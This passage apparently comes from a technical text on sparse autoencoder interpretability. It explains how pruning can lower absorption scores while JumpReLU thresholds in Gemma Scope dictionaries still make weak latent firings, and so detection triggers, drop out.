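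Pruning can lower the absorption score without making triggers work better. If pruning weakens the letter's representation or disables the absorber, a miss no longer counts as absorption, but a rule would still miss the input. The standard test also trains a new probe and reselects the main latents for each model, whereas a deployed rule keeps its old latent and threshold.

Gupte and colleagues prove that the average squared change in the activations limits the increase in reconstruction error, but their theory does not settle how triggers behave. They assume that a small change in the input causes only a proportionally small change in the dictionary's output. The Gemma Scope dictionaries used in these tests break this assumption, because a JumpReLU latent's activation jumps at its threshold.

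The same jump makes weak firings the most likely to be lost. If pruning lowers a latent's score by 0.25, a firing at 1.00 survives, but one at 0.22, the parent's activation under partial absorption in the toy experiment, disappears. Pruning could therefore turn partial absorption into missed triggers with little effect on the clear examples that people usually check. Nobody has measured this, so a designer would have to rerun the labelled test set on the pruned model and reset the threshold.
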